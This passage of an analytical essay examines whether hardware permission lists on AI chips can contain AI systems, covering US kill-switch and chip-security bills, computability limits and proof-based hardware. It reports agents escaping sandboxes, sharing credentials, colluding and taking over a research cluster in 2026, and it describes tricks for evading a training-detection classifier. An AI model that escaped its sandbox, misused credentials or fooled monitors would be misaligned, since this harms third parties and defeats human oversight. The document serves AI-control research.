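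Most of these objections no longer apply when the chips' owner also issues the permissions. A company that wants to restrain an AI system on its own chips could keep the signing keys on machines the system cannot reach. It would not depend on a foreign government or reveal its workload to anyone. It would still risk outages, and the scheme would not restrain the company itself.

A licence is also an imprecise way to stop an AI system in an emergency. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a policy explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that shutdown is possible at many levels, from a single chip to a network address or a whole data centre, and that different organizations control each level. Broader shutdowns cause more disruption, so officials have to know where an incident is coming from and who controls the narrowest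 switch that would end it. If an AI system has copied itself to unknown machines, a licence issuer might have to refuse renewals to many innocent owners.

### What two American bills require

Two bills before the US Congress deal with parts of this problem, but neither would require chips to check operations against a list.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies that operate AI systems to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. Disabling a capability is the closest the bill comes to a permission list, but "capability" refers to what the AI system can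 do, and the bill imposes no design requirements on chips. A company could apparently comply with ordinary software on its own servers, where an AI system that had taken over those servers might be able to access it.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company keeps entirely to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face intrusion that preceded the bill began in a test of an unreleased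 model.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The Chip Security Act addresses chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also qualify. Sellers would have to report failed checks and evidence of tampering. The quoted provisions neither require a chip to stop working after diversion nor restrict what it computes.

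The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so Rehman calculates that they might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. She also argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before inspectors arrive.

Even the feasibility of the basic requirement is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

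The Chip Security Act is much closer to becoming law than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the act. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. The negotiators may have changed the deadlines and definitions in the March version.

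## What a list of permitted operations cannot tell apart

Signatures, counters and expiring licences protect a permission list from tampering. They leave open whether a list of operations, even one that nobody can change or bypass, could stop a harmful AI model while letting a harmless one run. The main argument that it could not has three premises:

1. A useful AI chip must permit matrix multiplication and a few other operations.
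2. Those operations can run any model of similar size.
3. Whether a model is harmful depends on its weights and on how people use it.

If all three are true, a list that permits useful models also permits harmful ones of the same size.

### Same operations, different weights

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the most common neural networks consist only of additions, multiplications and activation functions. Activation functions are non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Language models also need exponentials and division for attention, the step that relates each token to the others. An owner could not shorten this list much. Without any non-linear step, for example, the layers of a simple network would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying data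 by two fixed matrices, A and then B, gives the same result as multiplying it once by their product AB.

Suppose somebody retrains Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests. As with the approved code for Llama 70B, the altered model can use the same kernels as the original, and in the same order for a prompt of the same length. Only the numbers in memory differ, and a list of operations doesn't cover those.

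The same weights can have harmless and harmful uses. A model that finds security flaws in a company's own server can also find them in someone else's, and the two requests may differ only in the server's address.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis that proposes recognizing AI work by the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This measure could help distinguish a language model from a database, but not the original Llama from the altered one.

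### One instruction is enough

The theory of universal computation supports the claim that a few operations can run any model. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and showed that one such machine can imitate all the others. A system that can do the same is called Turing-complete. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) informally describes this as the ability to carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory.

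A computer needs only one kind of instruction to be Turing-complete. The best-known example is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Each instruction gives two memory locations, A and B, and a place in the program, C. The computer subtracts the number in A from the number in B and stores the result in B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to C; otherwise it continues with the next instruction.

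Suppose A holds 5, B holds 7 and a spare location Z holds 0. Three SUBLEQ instructions add A to B:

1. Subtract A from Z. Z becomes −5.
2. Subtract Z from B. B becomes 7 − (−5) = 12.
3. Subtract Z from itself. Z returns to 0, ready for the next addition.

Repeated additions give multiplication, and the jumps give loops and decisions. A permission list with a single entry can therefore permit every possible program.

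SUBLEQ includes a jump, which a circuit for matrix multiplication lacks. But Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) that the ordinary operations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, are enough to execute SUBLEQ if the network runs in a loop. They worked out the weights by hand instead of training them. Their network has nine layers, and its output becomes its next input. The input holds a program, a memory and a scratchpad. Each pass executes one SUBLEQ instruction, so a longer program needs more passes but no more layers.

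Giannou and colleagues warn that the way they built their networks by hand has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. Their result shows what the permitted operations could compute, but it doesn't show that any existing model works this way.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) explains that a network with a fixed number of layers is not Turing-complete if it runs only once. It becomes Turing-complete if it can repeat its layers with enough memory, or if it can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Language models normally generate text by adding one token and running again, so a chip that serves them already takes part in such a loop. Restricting the number format doesn't remove this ability. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* cites a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can be Turing-complete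 even if each token can attend only to tokens at fixed distances from it.

### Multiplying without a multiplication instruction

A set of operations can be universal regardless of how many steps it needs for a given computation. The 16-operation chip described earlier has a multiplication instruction, MUL, and a matrix instruction, MATMUL. Suppose its owner blocks both and a program needs to multiply two 8-bit numbers, 200 and 13.

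The program can use shift-and-add multiplication, which is long multiplication in binary. To multiply 200 by 13, it reads the binary digits of 13 (00001101) from right to left, starting with the number 200 and doubling it after each digit. Wherever the digit is 1, it adds the current number to a total.

| Digit of 13, from the right | Value of the digit | 200 after doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
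| 1st | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2nd | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 3rd | 1 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4th | 1 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 5th to 8th | 0 | 3,200 to 25,600 | 2,600 |

MUL would have given the same answer, 2,600. For any two 8-bit numbers, the method takes eight tests, seven doublings and at most eight additions, or up to 23 steps, not counting the instructions that run the loop. Doubling is adding a number to itself, so the program needs only addition and a way to test a digit.

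Blocking those as well would make the chip nearly useless, and there would still be other ways to do the same calculations. A program could store all 65,536 products of two 8-bit numbers in a 128-kilobyte table and look up each answer. If a model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, its matrix multiplications need only additions and subtractions.

Removing MUL therefore makes multiplication perhaps 23 times slower but does not prevent it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 68.7 billion multiplications. Without MUL, they would take as many as 1.6 trillion steps.

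### Where speed, size and fixed weights matter

A 23-fold slowdown could be an obstacle. A one-month training run would take nearly two years, and by then the model might no longer be worth finishing. But a ten-second answer would take nearly four minutes, which would hardly trouble someone who wanted instructions for a weapon. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that restrictions on data-centre chips could be effective even if people can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, provided it runs much more slowly there.

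But the slowdown affects every model that needs multiplication. An owner who wants harmless models to run fast has to permit the fast circuits, and then the altered Llama runs as fast as the original. The limits of real computers therefore weaken the argument from universal computation more than they weaken the argument about lists. SUBLEQ could take an impractically long time to run a large model, but a harmful model of the same shape as a permitted one can use the same fast circuits.

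A list could also limit the size of the matrices a chip may multiply, in the hope of excluding large models. Software can get around this by dividing the matrices into blocks. If the limit were 4,096 by 4,096, software could still multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices by doing eight multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 blocks and adding up the results. A limit on total memory is harder to avoid, because a model that doesn't fit has to be fetched in pieces from slower storage. Either limit would separate large models from small ones, which is useful if large models are more dangerous, but neither could separate two models of the same size.

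The argument does not apply to chips with fixed weights, since a hardwired chip runs only its own model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, which proposes such chips, says that training needs programmable hardware but that this flexibility is wasteful for running a finished model. A programmable chip could get part of the same benefit by checking a digest of the weights. In both cases the list is of approved models instead of operations, so somebody has to judge each model first.

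Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting how people use an approved model by running small classifiers beside it to check whether its work follows the rules. The classifiers would need access to the model's inputs and outputs. Petrie and Aarne also list access to the accelerator's workload data as a requirement for a programmable checker. A circuit that receives only operation codes would not meet that requirement.

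### Running models and training them

A less ambitious goal is to let people run models while preventing them from training new ones. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors, so it might seem to need operations that running a model does not.

In this example, one layer of a model processes 2,048 tokens at once. The input X has 4,096 numbers for each token, and the weights W form a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The chip runs the layer by computing Y = XW. To train the layer, the chip also needs a matrix G, which records how the model's error would change if each number in Y changed slightly.

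| Step | Calculation | Multiplications | Needed to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | X × W | 34.4 billion | Yes |
| How the error depends on the weights | X transposed × G | 34.4 billion | No |
| How the error depends on the input | G × W transposed | 34.4 billion | No |
| Simplest update of the weights | W minus a small multiple of the second row's result | 16.8 million | No |

Almost all the extra work in training, compared with running the model, is matrix multiplication. A list of permitted operations could not usefully exclude multiplication by a transposed matrix, because attention uses it when the model is running. Updating the weights takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, about 1/2,000 of the work in the forward pass. If the accelerator blocked the update, the host's main processor could do it.

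A list of approved kernels would do somewhat better. It could leave out kernels written specially for training, such as the backward version of FlashAttention. Developers could still do the same calculations more slowly with general kernels for multiplying and adding. To prevent that, the list would have to exclude general kernels and permit only programs written for particular models. The chip would also have to stop software from changing the weights.

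Some kinds of training need no backward pass. In an evolution strategy, the developer makes small random changes to the weights, runs each version and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best, so the chip only runs models. Giannou and colleagues describe a 13-layer looped transformer that receives the weights of a second, small network as part of its input and trains that network. The transformer's own weights never change, so a monitor would observe only forward passes.

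Reinforcement learning also makes the boundary between training and running a model less useful. A model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers only requires running the model, so chips restricted to running models could do a large share of the work while a few unrestricted chips did the updates.

Training can nevertheless look different from the outside, as the studies of electric current showed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

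They then spent five rounds alternately designing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evader could inspect the previous classifier. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that it filled less than half of each. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and train only when its estimated probability of training was low. These tricks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the new classifier detected the others 43–87% of the time. When training was spread across several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of cases, even with new disguises.

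Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy gives the defender a lasting advantage. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them. This is a strong constraint if the observer knows how many tokens the chip processed. Otherwise, an evader can hide a little training among a lot of ordinary running, though the training is then slower. It may be too slow for building a leading model from scratch but acceptable for a small change to an existing one. The only disguise that the final classifier caught less than half the time was a diluted form of training for LoRA adapters. Such adapters can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

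The classifier also had a false-alarm rate of about 3%, so 100,000 chips doing permitted work would set off about 3,000 alarms in every 30-second window. A regulator could reduce the number of alarms by accepting that the classifier would miss more training. An owner who controls the software could also report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari want hardware to protect the readings, the channel that carries them and the classifier.

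Even perfect detection would address only part of the risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulators concentrated on training because models once got their capabilities from training compute. Models can now gain ability by computing longer on each question, so a rule that restricts only training covers less than it once did.

### What a monitor can enforce

The classifier looks for patterns over time, whereas a simple permission list judges each operation separately. Many mechanisms lie between the two. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes them as a class, which includes any mechanism that monitors a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and most hardware protection work this way. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or might have done with different inputs.

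Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. The term has this technical meaning here and does not refer to AI safety in general. Three conditions follow from the way a monitor works:

- It must be possible to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable.
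- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

A permission list meets all three conditions, since the bad thing is an attempt to execute an unlisted operation. A monitor with a little memory can enforce rules that a list cannot. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit to record whether the program has read a file, and once it has, the monitor blocks any attempt to send. A permission list could only forbid sending entirely or always allow it.

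No such monitor can exactly enforce a rule about information flow, such as one that forbids a program to reveal a secret number. If the program prints 7, it breaks the rule only if it would have printed something else for a different secret. A monitor observes only one run, so it can't tell whether that is the case. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as never printing anything after reading the secret, but this also stops harmless programs.

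A monitor also cannot guarantee that something good eventually happens. It could stop a company's AI system from running an unapproved job but could not make it run an approved one.

The rule "never produce instructions for a biological weapon" would probably count as a safety property, since a violation is complete once the text appears. Schneider's theorem therefore doesn't rule out enforcing it. But the monitor must be able to detect a violation from the steps it observes. If the original Llama and the altered one produce the same sequence of operations, a monitor that receives only that sequence has to permit both or stop both. More memory or a more complicated rule would not help, because the monitor's input is the same in both cases.

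Schneider's result covers only mechanisms that observe a program as it runs. A checker that analyses the program beforehand has information about all its possible runs and might enforce more, though Schneider left open how much.

### Whether anyone can decide that a program is harmless

Analyzing a program before it runs has a different limit. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

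*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) applied this to an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose an algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms humans.
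3. The new program harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. The supposed algorithm could therefore decide whether T stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as preventing an AI from acting when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. This requires determining whether the AI would do harm. The paper concludes that neither problem is computable.

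Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes the result. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some have and others lack. Melo and colleagues give the example of whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's form. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that an algorithm can easily decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

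An operation register avoids the theorem in a similar way. The chip checks each instruction when it arrives, so it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever reach a forbidden one, which no algorithm can do for every program. The theorem matters only when somebody wants to know whether a program made of permitted instructions is harmless.

Even there, the impossibility proofs show less than the title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that their proof applies only to arbitrary programs. People can still settle particular cases without a method that works for all programs. One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples is busy beavers, very small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. An online collaboration settled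 the last of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no algorithm can do this for machines of every size.

Real computers also have limited memory, so a machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle somebody could check everything it might do. In practice, there are far too many states to check by brute force. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, or 640 billion bits, which gives 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states. Listing every input to a model is also impractical, because a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

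Gumbau Mezquita adds that a general AI might modify itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite machine it could become, and no algorithm can decide such questions for all finite machines. The owner of one particular chip seems to need a weaker guarantee than that, but checking even one large machine is still difficult.

The most important reply is that a chip can refuse to run any program nobody has verified, so it doesn't have to decide correctly about every program. This approach will block some harmless programs, so it doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, but it may still keep people safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default and any permission list work the same way. Schneider's analysis also supports this reply, because stopping additional runs can never violate a safety property.

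*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware based on this idea. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and a GPU would not run any program without one. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and the paper cites a proof checker only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as it could not alter the checker.

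Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct for a finite machine whose complete behaviour is known. But harm to people also depends on the world outside the machine, and nobody has a complete formal description of that. A proof can only establish that a program meets its specification, and the specification can omit a way of causing harm. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as preventing access to a computer without valid credentials.

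Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems only from operations proved safe, in such a way that every combination stays safe. This approach can justify a permission list only for properties that survive combination. Stopping is one such property, since each addition or multiplication finishes in a limited time, and so does any fixed sequence of them. But even the most dangerous model consists of individually harmless additions and multiplications, so a list of harmless operations doesn't guarantee a harmless system. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of stopping doesn't make a system aligned with human values. The guarantee only makes it possible in principle to decide whether the system is aligned.

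That guarantee can also disappear once the model becomes part of an agent. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of the same paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that a language model that always stops can become part of an agent that never stops if another program keeps calling the model. They propose a counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of steps. A hardware allowance could serve as that counter if restarting the agent did not refill the allowance.

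They also propose filtering the output through a separate program, the judge, which checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The filtered system is then aligned by the judge's standard, regardless of its weights. They recognize that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

Refusing to run anything unverified would make an AI system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this proposal and rejected it. They argue that formal verification works for restricted programs such as train scheduling, but that people would want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which they think require unrestricted programs and information about the whole world. Gumbau Mezquita similarly objects that requiring proofs would prevent a system from taking a safe action if the proof was too complex to produce or check.

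Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs that pass their test will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would help discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs. Until that conversion works for the abilities people want from language models, a chip that required a proof of harmlessness would have to block the language models that people now buy accelerators to run.

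## Whether a fixed list can hold a highly capable system

An owner who gives up on proving a model harmless could still seek a narrower guarantee, that the chip never executes an operation outside its list. The strongest hope for hardware limits is that this guarantee would hold however intelligent the system is. A more intelligent system can write better programs and argue more persuasively, but it can't make a circuit do something physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". On the hypothetical 16-operation chip, a program that requests MATMUL while bit 13 is 0 gets a fault, whoever wrote it.

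This is true as far as it goes. A correct filter would hold against a system of any ability, which nobody can claim for passwords or human supervision. But using such a filter to contain an AI system requires four things:

1. The finished chip behaves as its design specifies.
2. The design enforces the intended rule, and the rule prevents the harm.
3. All the computing that matters passes through the filter.
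4. Nobody deceives the issuers who decide what goes on the list.

A more intelligent system is more likely to notice where the chip departs from its design, to find unfiltered computers and to mislead people, though it can't rewire a finished chip. Even without an opponent, all four requirements are less likely to be met together than any one alone. If each had an independent 95% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 81% of the time.

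### Hardware that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro call a device "provably compliant hardware" if there is a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and the GPU that will not run programs without proofs. They compare the specification to a law of physics. Software on such a GPU could no more break the specification than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine.

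In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows an action. A "meta-contract" controls changes to other contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure. A permission list and the circuit that enforces it would be a simple contract, and a requirement for three signatures out of five would be a simple meta-contract. The scheme would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories that make them.

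A proof would need precise models of the hardware, of what an adversary can do, and of which outcomes are acceptable. For the 16-operation chip, much of the hardware part is easy. The lookup depends on four bits of the instruction and 16 bits of the operation register, so it has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible inputs, and a computer could check them all in under a second. Showing that no program can change a locked register is harder, because the proof must cover every sequence of instructions, but El-Hadedy's proof for the WADJET gate did this for a real circuit of modest size.

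A proof's model of the adversary has to exclude some abilities. If it assumes the adversary can run any program but cannot reset the chip or disturb its power supply, the proof guarantees nothing against someone who can do either. Outcomes are the hardest part to define. "MATMUL never runs" is easy to specify, but nobody has a formal definition of "this system never helps anyone build a weapon".

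Tegmark and Omohundro present much of this as unsolved research. A chip is a physical object that only approximately behaves like the ones and zeros in its design, so somebody would have to calculate how large the errors could be and what they would allow. Tegmark and Omohundro would also like proofs that a device's sensors detect every physically possible attack. If a device erases its keys when it detects tampering, an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable the device.

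### Proofs about a model of the world

The most detailed published criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and rules, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For example, engineers used a formal verification tool to check software on the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered bugs in the program but not the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

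Dickson is most sceptical about proofs that involve people. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating several years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

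One reader called this a straw man, because the proposals also include narrower guarantees, such as a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. Omohundro answered similarly in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay. The machine would refuse any sequence that a responsible authority had not signed, so it would not have to judge whether a sequence was dangerous, and the proof would cover only the refusal. He also pointed out that engineers can prove limits on a physical system without simulating it. For example, they can use conservation of energy to prove how far a weight on an ideal spring can move.

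Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers have reliable design rules, and a computer could prove that a new design follows them. A commenter replied that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could satisfy every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out.

Another commenter, who supports programs that carry proofs, said that protecting a program from attack is different from proving that it is no threat to anything else. Such a proof requires a description of every system the program might affect, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Omohundro answered that he mainly wants proofs for "much more mundane things", such as software and hardware that a hostile AI cannot exploit.

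A hardware permission list is one of these mundane things. Like the DNA machine, it checks a simple condition, and whoever writes the list makes the judgement. Most of Dickson's objections therefore apply to the step from "this chip executes only listed operations" to "this AI system is contained", which the proof doesn't cover. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a similar view of verified software in general. He broadly favours using AI to produce it but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

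Even when a rule is purely formal, it can be impossible to prove that some cases satisfy it, although they do. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed proof system has this limit because individual cases can contain more information than the system can capture, and that extra computing power doesn't help. A chip that refuses whatever lacks a proof would therefore block some harmless programs, but the limit wouldn't make it less secure.

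### Whether the chip matches its design

Dickson's most practical objection does apply to permission lists. Someone with a correct proof about a machine still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same transistors and wires and no hidden additions. He concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, and that giving inspectors that access would create new security risks.

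Part of this task is checking that a scan of a finished chip matches the code from which engineers generated its layout, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2016 demonstration of how small a mismatch could be, in which researchers hid one extra component in a chip. The component gradually charged up when software ran a rare instruction and eventually opened a back door. A proof about the original design would not have revealed it.

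Even a chip that nobody has sabotaged can behave differently from the specification that a proof relies on. The best-known verified operating system core, seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the processor worked as specified. When researchers disclosed the Meltdown flaw in 2018, seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors, although the proof contained no mistake. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading some cells in a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring cells, so a program could alter data that it had no permission to write.

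That weakness does not directly affect an operation register, because the register is a different kind of circuit from main memory. But if start-up code copies the list from main memory into the register, the copy in memory needs protection too.

This requirement is easier to meet for a small circuit than for a whole chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to be infeasible to prove every component secure under all relevant conditions, and suggest concentrating on the most critical ones. One of Petrie's off-switch circuits has about one two-millionth as many transistors as an H100. Inspectors could take apart a sample of chips and examine that circuit closely, but they would still have to search the rest of the chip for ways to bypass it.

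### Whether the rule prevents the harm

A chip can perfectly enforce the wrong rule. The rule may contain a technical mistake, such as overlooking the overlap between eight-bit and four-bit instructions on Blackwell chips, or it may not achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues write that even if a government could confirm that a model's training stayed under a given number of operations, it would need a separate analysis to determine whether the limit made anyone safer. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, so better engineering alone would not be enough.

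A fixed list of operations cannot prevent a model from being used harmfully, because harmful and harmless models use the same operations. But a list or a missing circuit can stop a particular chip from ever using its fast matrix circuits, or restrict it to running one model. The claim that hardware can hold a system of any intelligence is convincing for these narrow goals, though people usually mean something broader by containment.

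### Computing that never reaches the filter

A perfect filter on one chip has no effect on other chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms, so each year of delay adds to the unfiltered stock. In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro noted that Llama 3.1 8B could already run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a $90 hobby computer. He thought people had probably already missed the opportunity for tight controls on GPUs and data centres.

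When a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require all AI systems to operate on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous. Unfiltered chips will be common during that period, which greatly weakens the case for relying on a filter in the near term.

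An owner with one data centre has a smaller task. The AI system's weights start on the owner's machines, and the system can use outside computers only if it can reach them. The filter therefore covers everything only if the network boundary holds, and several such boundaries failed in 2026.

### Valid credentials and open boundaries in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models working as agents, which choose and carry out their own steps. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could not connect to the internet directly, but they could get software packages from an internal service with limited internet access. The agents used this permitted service to get out of their sandboxes. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service after earlier trouble and removed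 exposed credentials, but the agents soon got out again.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. OpenAI counted 14 such credentials, all of which let the holder change data. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws.

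Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In one case, a model obtained a security company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed until August.

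A model can also take unauthorized actions when there is no faulty boundary to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model then took unauthorized actions.

The incidents show that a request can carry a valid password or key without coming from the rightful owner. The same weakness could affect a permission list. WADJET's gate, for example, runs whatever the approving authority seals. If staff log in to that authority with a password, an agent that finds the password could get any job approved.

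A list of permitted operations would not have prevented any of these break-ins. On the accelerators, the models were generating text, which any useful list must permit. The attacks consisted of network requests and programs run on ordinary processors. A list of approved models would not have helped either, because the companies had chosen to run these models.

A list of permitted network destinations would have been more relevant than a list of permitted chip operations. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The physical version of that list is a test machine with no network connection, which prevents network access just as a missing circuit prevents a chip operation. OpenAI's case was harder because the agents needed software packages, so the service they abused would have been on the list. OpenAI could have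 copied approved packages to an isolated machine in advance, though this would have been less convenient.

One part of the OpenAI incident does support hardware limits. By 19 July the agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Someone with that access can normally replace drivers and switch off software filters, but a properly locked operation register would have stayed in force. The incident therefore confirms the worry behind hardware lists, that AI systems can take control of the software around them, although such a list would not have stopped the agents from doing the same harm.

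### Whether the issuers can be deceived

A signature on a new list shows which key signed it, but not whether the signer understood the list. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that small, powerful groups become targets. They would replace human discretion with precise conditions in secure hardware. But people must still choose those conditions, and if a meta-contract lets people vote on changes, an AI system can try to persuade the voters.

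Requiring several signatures helps much less against deception than against theft. A thief has to steal each key separately, while one convincing but false safety report could persuade all five signers.

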